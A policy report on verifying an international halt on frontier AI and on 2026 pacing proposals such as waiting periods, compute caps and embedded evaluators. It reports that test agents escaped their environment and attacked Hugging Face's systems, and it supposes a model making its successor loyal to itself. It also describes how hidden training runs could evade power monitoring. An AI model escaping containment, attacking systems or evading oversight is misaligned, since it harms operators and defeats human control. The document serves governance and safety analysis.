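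New chips are the easiest part to track. ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC manufactures nearly all of those chips, and three firms make the special memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory expect that inspectors could follow every new chip from these factories, and that governments could halt production if necessary. They analyze only whether this is technically possible. One political difficulty is that TSMC is based in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections without being a party to the nuclear treaty, and the draft agreement suggests a similar arrangement for chips.

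Finding the chips already in use is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch could identify which company owned 15.7 million of them, but its catalogue of large data centres, drawn from public sources, contained only 15% of the total. Intelligence agencies could certainly find more. Still, Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips might remain unaccounted for, and the draft estimates that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

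How easily inspectors could find a hidden cluster depends mainly on its size. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's findings with the draft agreement's estimates of how long each cluster would take to reach the prohibited level of 10^24 operations.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 operations | How easy it is to find |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Very hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Satellites usually detect its cooling equipment, unless the owner disguises it |
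| 1,000 | 12 days | Its cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's |
| 100 | 117 days | Fits in a 12-metre shipping container |
| 16 | 2 years | Needs no registration |

A cluster too small for satellites to detect could therefore break the draft's limit of 10^24 operations within two weeks. However, that limit is far below the compute used for frontier models. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would take about 23 days to match GPT-4's training and more than three years to reach 10^27 operations. Inspectors could probably enforce a ban on runs of 10^27 operations, but would struggle to enforce the draft's limit. The draft seems to reflect this difficulty. Its main text gives governments 120 days to register every cluster above the size limit, but according to an appendix, registering those with about 16 chips is expected to take until the second year.

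Once inspectors know about a site, they have to find out what its chips are doing. The draft *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) groups the possible checks into those on the chips, those around them and information from staff. Checks on the chips could be precise, but according to the draft, the security of current chips probably would not withstand a determined government. It cites an estimate that better mechanisms would take two to five years to develop.

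A power meter outside a data centre could detect AI training without any monitoring on the chips themselves. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. Chips that answer users' requests don't share this rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) developed a way to detect the rhythm even when it drifts. In their simulations, it detected nearly all undisguised training runs. An operator could hide a run from a short observation by varying the work in each step greatly, but this made training much less efficient, and a day's observation still caught most of these runs. Kimpson, Baker and Graham have not tested the method on a real data centre, and other equipment with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms.

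### What they could not see

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that under a cap on compute, even one below the amounts now in common use, developers could still make progress with better data and algorithms. Regulators would then have to keep lowering the cap, eventually until it covered clusters too small for inspectors to find.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with a research ban. Scher considers clusters of eight H100s effectively undetectable, although they would be enough for about half of the innovations in the study mentioned earlier. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers would eventually need enough chips to attract attention. Governments could also watch the researchers, since only thousands or tens of thousands of people can probably advance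 the frontier.

Some of Scher's methods have precedents. The US financial regulator has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010, and American nuclear power plants have had resident inspectors since 1978. Others are less attractive, such as lie detectors, which scientists have not shown to be reliable, and monitoring software on researchers' computers. He guesses that making the research a crime would cut the effort put into it by 90–99%, because most people obey the law and investors would leave. That would slow progress greatly, but a secret government programme would be the least likely to stop.

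Monitoring scientists also becomes less useful as AI does more of the research. A government can track the careers of 10,000 scientists, but a developer can copy an AI that does research as easily as any other program. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says it may be very difficult to build checks that a highly capable AI could not defeat.

*The Closing Window* argues that a halt must begin before anyone trains a dangerous model. A frontier model can run on only a few chips, even though training it takes many. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and no government could prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. This is a strong objection to waiting for clearer evidence of danger. If that evidence is a model that can automate AI research, inspectors would have to control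 other uses of chips as well as training, and at far smaller sites.

### How long countries would keep their word

An agreement to pause could become less stable as chips accumulated. Gan models a pause between the United States and China in which each pays to monitor the other. The monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating, but neither country will pay more for it than it gains from the pause. At the start, a follower that cheated would need 12 months to catch the halted leader, which gives the leader time to respond. But compute keeps growing during the pause, and after two years the follower would need less than six months. The leader must then detect cheating sooner, which costs more. In Gan's example, the necessary monitoring becomes too expensive after about 19 months.

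| Assumption | How long the agreement is worth keeping |
|---|---|
| Gan's main example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do an equal, verified amount of safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It is never worth starting |

Gan's exact figures mean little, because he assumed how much each country values the pause and what monitoring costs. But if he is roughly right, a pause of several years needs cheap monitoring or a limit on chip production. The AI Futures Project has proposed that the two countries pause for five years from 2035, which is longer than any of these examples would support. The draft agreement's power to cap chip production would help, because the follower's catch-up time shrinks only as compute grows.

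### Where governments stand

World leaders discussed AI at length during the opening week of the UN General Assembly in September 2026. According to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, and the secretary-general, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing". The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, wanted governments to halt the most dangerous work, especially recursive self-improvement. He reports that no government asked for a general halt. President Trump opposes international control of AI, which is a serious obstacle because a halt without the United States would leave out the country with most of the world's AI compute.

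Trump was nevertheless willing to talk to China. The Chinese president, Xi Jinping, visited Washington that week. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The two governments did announce a regular dialogue on AI, a channel for reporting incidents, and faster work on military crisis communications, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

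The American announcement referred to "SI incidents" and the Chinese one to "AI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", which is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), so the hotline is not specifically about superintelligence in the usual sense. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes mistrust and accusations of AI theft as obstacles to cooperation. On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still described the channel as planned, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. He said the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep them under human oversight.

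Setting up a hotline would still leave governments far from a halt. The draft agreement outlines six stages of cooperation, with secure communication channels in the second, negotiations on training limits in the third and a full agreement in the fourth. Progress can be quick once governments want it. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a nuclear hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests that August. But they had been negotiating about tests since 1958, whereas the United States and China have not begun to negotiate a limit on AI training.

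Official Chinese documents treat loss of control as a real danger. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a Chinese government standards committee published in September 2024, warned that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. A revised version in 2025 made preventing loss of control one of its principles. In November 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

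None of these documents proposes a halt. In August 2025 the Chinese government launched a plan to spread AI throughout the economy, and its 2023 proposal for governing AI opposed efforts to obstruct other countries' development of the technology. Chinese officials could easily see a halt as such an effort, since it would begin while the United States was several months ahead. American officials worry that China would use the time to catch up, so an agreement would have to reassure both governments.

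### Comparison with nuclear arms control

One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks that slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. Two differences support this view. Private companies own most frontier AI and sell access to it, whereas the missiles earned no money and belonged to the governments that agreed to limit them. The chips that serve AI customers can also be used to train a dangerous model. Second, a country that halts AI might have to give up the hope of a decisive advantage. The superpowers didn't have to do this, because each already had enough weapons to deter the other when they limited their arsenals.

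Other features of AI make an agreement easier. Gan observes that rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and share a large stake. Only two countries lead in AI, and both would lose if a superintelligence escaped control. Large computing clusters are easy to spot, and their chips come from a handful of factories. Inspectors have done comparable work, making hundreds of visits in the first few years of a 1991 treaty on nuclear missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency now runs more than 1,400 cameras in nuclear facilities worldwide.

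Scarce chips make an agreement easier to verify because inspectors can count them, but leaders would first have to be convinced that the danger justifies giving up a lead. If they were, a halt on the largest training runs could probably be enforced for a year or two, because it would be hard to build and hide a site big enough for one. A halt lasting decades would also have to ban smaller runs and research, and enforcement of those bans would be much less certain.

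Governments could start by banning only what they can detect. The 1963 test ban left out underground explosions because they were hard to distinguish from earthquakes, and a 1974 treaty limited those explosions to 150 kilotons instead of banning them. An AI treaty could similarly prohibit only training runs that need more than about 10,000 chips, then lower the limit as inspection improved. Governments would agree on this far more easily than on the full draft, but developers could keep improving their methods on smaller clusters, just as the superpowers moved their nuclear tests underground after 1963 and continued them until the early 1990s.

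## Slowing AI development without stopping it

Pacing is a middle option between funding safety research and halting AI development. Developers keep training models, but they take longer over each improvement or wait before using a new model to build the next one. Because researchers still get newer models to study, pacing should hinder safety work less than a halt would. If it delayed dangerous AI by a year and left safety work at full speed, the 4-year gap in the earlier example would shrink to 3. Moving chips and staff from capabilities research to safety would shrink it further. A delay that long would be hard to achieve, since forecasters estimate that the measures proposed so far would delay dangerous AI by anywhere from a few days to about a year.

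### How pacing gained support in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack did little damage, but it alarmed people because the agents had organised it themselves. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

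Days after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that their companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that competition made it very hard for any company or country to slow down alone. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, not an immediate slowdown. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at a rival, hoped the companies would start designing those tools before the government got involved.

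The Next Web's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both officially endorsed the letter. On the day the letter appeared, Sam Altman said in a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis had recently called for an international body to set standards for new models, and that Altman and Elon Musk supported the idea. Mark Zuckerberg was less enthusiastic, saying that tight control of AI would mean "abandoning our values".

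In September Amodei went further than the letter and argued that companies should already be slowing down. Besides the Hugging Face attack, he was worried that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His essay proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access much like an employee's. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
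2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some of this would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance. Meanwhile the United States keeps its export controls on AI chips.

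*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk responded favourably. Hassabis had said earlier in the year that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined it. Agreeing required little at this stage, because Anthropic had committed only to the first step and nobody had yet worked out the limits in the second.

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord on what Trump calls "super intelligence". The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei later wrote that the accord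 recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. But none of the reported commitments limits how fast a company may develop AI, and Trump used the occasion to back more data centres, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*.

### Amodei's five principles for law

In his November essay, Amodei outlined a law with five elements. Lifland quotes the first four in detail.

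1. **Risk assessments.** A company would assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to make future models more capable. A qualified agency could lengthen this waiting period substantially.
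5. **Pacing the frontier.** For this, Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain levels of ability until safety and security have improved to match.

The government could also block a company from training a model, using it internally or releasing it if the risk to the public was unacceptable. The power to block training and internal use matters because a model can do harm before anyone sells it, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

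The fourth principle is the most original. AI companies have used AI in their research for years, for instance to write code that filters training data, so a law against all such use would ban much harmless work. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor, which would build its own, without people taking part or understanding the process. Amodei thinks that this may soon be possible and that no company should do it. He likens the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

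### What the companies have done

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model from November to January to improve alignment and better protect the model's weights from theft. Its CEO, Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Outside evaluators have started work inside the company. Anthropic has also moved a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, according to a commenter on StanislavKrym's post about the delay.

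When a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic will also, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. It can still use the model for safety research or sell it during that time. The wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. Investors did not seem alarmed, as Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026).

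Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway. Someone replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception. That is a reasonable answer to an accusation of lying, but Anthropic could also have sincerely delayed its work at a convenient time. OpenAI's apparent compliance with the pause proposed in 2023 was hard to judge for the same reason.

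Other companies have done less, or have slowed down less willingly. OpenAI said in July that it hoped to contribute, along with other laboratories, to government-led work on pacing. According to the first commenter, safety problems in the autumn slowed OpenAI about as much as Anthropic's delay slowed Anthropic. If so, Anthropic gave up less of its lead than the six weeks suggest. Google, Meta and xAI signed the White House accord, but there is no public sign that any of them has delayed a model for pacing.

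### Why delaying a training run gains so little

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the AI Futures Project's model, however, such a delay gains a median of only two or three days. Lifland and his colleagues think this slightly underestimates the effect.

The estimate is so low because pretraining is only one part of a frontier company's research. While the run is delayed, researchers and the AI agents that help them can go on testing ideas, preparing data and improving existing models. If training efficiency rises tenfold a year, which was Epoch AI's best guess, six weeks of research lets the company get 30% more training out of the same chips. The model that Anthropic starts training in January can therefore be better than the one it would have started in November. The main loss is whatever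 the company would have learned from the delayed model, or done with it, in those six weeks.

A waiting period does more because it delays the use of each new model to help build the next. But Gould and Bostock (2026) explain in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The table puts their estimates, which are for superintelligence, beside those of the AI Futures Project.

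| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run put off by six weeks while other research continues | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60–90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
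| 60–90-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 60-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| Research limited to 15% of compute | The intelligence explosion | About a year |

The AI Futures Project's figures for waiting periods are medians from very wide ranges of possible outcomes. The forecasters assume that the company observes the 14-day period throughout the intelligence explosion, although Anthropic has promised only an experiment. They also assume that the 60–90-day rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, an assumption they call generous. Amodei's proposal would cover only significantly more capable models. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so their results are not an independent check. All the figures could be far off if the model is wrong about how much AI speeds up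 research.

Häggström was nearly speechless at the offer of a 14-day waiting period. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would come between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of ability. On that assumption, six waits would gain at most 12 weeks, since research continues during each one. That is far short of the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

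A company that wanted a larger delay could stop capabilities research as well as large training runs. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a limited version in which one company does this on its own terms and moves the staff to alignment and products instead of laying them off. It resumes if its competitors do not follow. Irving considers this better than a promise to stop if others stop first, because such a promise requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies seldom do. His version would cost much more than Anthropic's delay, but it would give competitors much stronger evidence that the company was serious.

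### Waiting periods, compute caps and proof of safety

A government could also slow AI by limiting how much of its compute a company uses for capabilities research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a cap of 15%, starting in January 2027. A company could use the rest to serve customers, run safeguards or do safety research, so most of its chips would earn money. In a separate illustration, they cut capabilities research from 64% of compute to 19% and raise the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. They estimate that the 15% cap would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. They say this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to arrange a longer slowdown.

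Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives a reason to expect a cap to work. METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI assistance, but Tadepalli argues that the company probably also gave its researchers more chips, which would bring the share due to AI below half. He uses a model in which

rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

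Suppose a cap cuts research from 64% to 15% of a company's compute, and the labour stays the same. Progress then falls to (15/64)^0.45, or about 52% of its earlier rate. If AI systems do nearly all the research, the cap also cuts the compute they run on by the same proportion, and progress falls to about 23%. However, a cap set as a percentage allows more research as the company buys chips. If its stock grows 2.5-fold a year, 15% of the larger stock will equal 64% of today's stock after about 19 months.

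According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a cap slows AI progress mostly while AI systems are still relatively weak. A waiting period, or a rule that companies may use only older models for research, allows faster progress at first but slows it more when models are very capable. This is better for safety, because the later period is more dangerous and the AI systems available by then can help more with alignment. A waiting period also encourages companies to release models to the public before using them for AI research, which gives society more warning. People who doubt that recursive self-improvement will be fast have little reason to object, because if they are right, a waiting period would delay progress very little.

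*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates caps on research compute as about as good as waiting periods before deployment, or slightly better, and rates the combination best. The cap slows research immediately, and the waiting period keeps slowing it later. The difference between the two policies is small enough that whichever is easier to pass would be the better choice.

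Both measures need somebody to check what a company's chips are doing. For a cap, companies would log and classify every job on their chips and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor would verify them. Larsen and Dean count work as capabilities research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. This is a strict answer to spillover, though they admit it leaves many borderline cases. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that extra checks could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all its compute, a company with a 15% allowance could secretly use 21%.

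Waiting periods need similar checks, because a company could run its new model on chips that nobody monitors. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, therefore wants audited reports on compute to come first. The reports would also show whether Anthropic had reduced its research during its delay or moved the chips to other experiments.

In August the AI Futures Project suggested a way to avoid some arguments about what counts as safety research. A company would have to devote a minimum share of its compute, eventually perhaps 25%, to safety work and publish nearly all the results and code. It could still do capabilities research with those chips, but its competitors would get the benefits free. But companies might keep their best methods out of the published work, which would make the safety research less relevant to their frontier models.

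Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, questions whether the extra compute for safety research has to come from capabilities research. In his main example, taking it from customer service early on lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying new capabilities. The best rule he tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the chance by less than one additional percentage point. This supports giving safety research more compute over slowing development, but only if the additional compute reliably produces safety knowledge. Gan also limits how much service customers can lose and how long any capability can be delayed, so his result is weak evidence about slowdowns of many years.

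The last method is to block a model until its developer has shown that it is safe enough. Evan Hubinger also prefers blocking the internal use of risky models to moving compute. Blocking is in principle the best targeted of the three methods, because it slows a company only when there is a danger. If a model tried to make its successor loyal to itself, the company would have to withdraw it and fix the problem, whereas a compute cap would leave it running on fewer chips. Companies would also have a reason to choose safer designs, even less efficient ones.

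But somebody must decide how much risk is acceptable. In the AI Futures Project's example, each company is allowed a 1% chance every month of causing a permanent loss of human control. If three companies each took this risk, the combined chance would reach 40% in 17 months. The forecasters acknowledge that this is enormous, and compare it with the American limit for aircraft of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. They chose the 1% limit to illustrate what the United States might achieve alone while staying ahead of China, starting from a 75% risk at full speed.

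Assessors would also have to estimate the risk accurately while companies pressed them for lower numbers. A hostile government could use its discretion to punish a particular company, which is harder with a cap that applies equally to all. In August the AI Futures Project considered risk limits the ideal method if governments could implement them well, but by December it opposed relying on them for now. That seems right while no test can establish whether a very capable model is aligned, but it is no reason to avoid using tests to catch models that are plainly unsafe.

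### Self-regulation and commercial advantage

Karpf accepts that Amodei's fears are genuine but objects that his plan lets the AI industry regulate itself. Bank supervisors have power because the law places them inside banks and the government can impose heavy fines. Evaluators who sit in Anthropic's offices at its invitation have no such power. If they earn far less than the employees beside them, many will eventually want jobs at the company, and if investors in Anthropic pay them well, they are not independent. Karpf compares them to the accountants at Arthur Andersen, who failed to expose the fraud at Enron.

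Amodei's November proposals would partly address this by legally requiring evaluators and licensed testing at every frontier company. Outside evaluators have also contradicted Anthropic, as METR did when it thought the company might already have crossed its threshold for automated research. The problem of pay and future jobs remains, but legislators could reduce it by funding evaluators publicly and making them wait before joining a company they have inspected.

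The second complaint is that pacing would help Anthropic commercially. Karpf argues that Amodei wants the government to require tests that Anthropic already performs, and that he was not worried enough to delay selling shares. Other critics, according to The Next Web, see letters such as *Pacing the Frontier* as an attempt by large companies to keep out new competitors. This is plausible for audits and paperwork, which large companies can afford more easily. It is less plausible for a waiting period, which holds back the company with the most capable model and lets its rivals catch up. Anthropic would bear much of that burden.

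Mowshowitz (2026) makes a more basic objection in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei's strategy depends on the belief that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz thinks even the best company's practices are nowhere near good enough for superintelligence. If so, encouraging other companies to copy them does not justify the race that Anthropic helps to drive.

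### Pacing without China

The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American laboratories paced themselves. One answer is that American pacing would also slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to copy and fewer advances to steal. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) adds that America's main advantage is its AI compute, which is about nine times China's. As AI systems do more of the research, that compute increasingly gives America a larger and faster research workforce.

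This advantage would survive a fairly strict cap. If the United States has nine units of compute and devotes 15% to capabilities research, it uses 1.35 units. China, with one unit, would use 0.64 if it devoted the same 64% as the uncapped company in Larsen and Dean's example. But if four American companies shared the 1.35 units equally, each would have about half as much as a single Chinese project that pooled everything. Parrack considers both this possibility and the risk that export controls fail. The calculation supports pacing for a limited time with strong controls on chips, but the case is weaker if China can obtain or steal what it lacks.

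The greater disagreement is over how much time safety researchers need. Lifland and his colleagues, who want many years of slowdown, think Amodei pays too little attention to international agreement. Amodei included such agreement among his three steps, and he has praised the new channel for reporting incidents to China. But he cannot rely on his own government to pursue further cooperation. Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety around the time he announced the accord, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The United States may therefore have to pace AI development alone, which will probably be enough only if researchers need no more than a year or two.

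### Bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a law that limits the pace of AI development. Sanders's bills would halt some of it, which is more than supporters of pacing want. Representative Ted Lieu tied the employees' letter to his proposal for an AI "kill switch". The White House is considering making its accord legally binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. However, binding audit rules alone would not slow development.

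In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. That month, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main AI bill already in Congress. The draft would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

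Six weeks later, Amodei's essay took a stronger position on all three points. It called for government agencies or licensed organisations to test models, and for a power to block those that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei also wrote that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. Companies that obeyed the law would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness. The change suggests that public criticism can change Anthropic's position, but the essay is only an outline, and critics will want to see whether the next draft bill matches it.

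Amodei also supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, which would tighten control of AI chips. They would help preserve the American lead that his plan depends on, without requiring American companies to slow down. Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions on AI are growing ahead of a shift in the balance of power in Washington. Supporters of pacing will probably have to introduce their bills in the new Congress.
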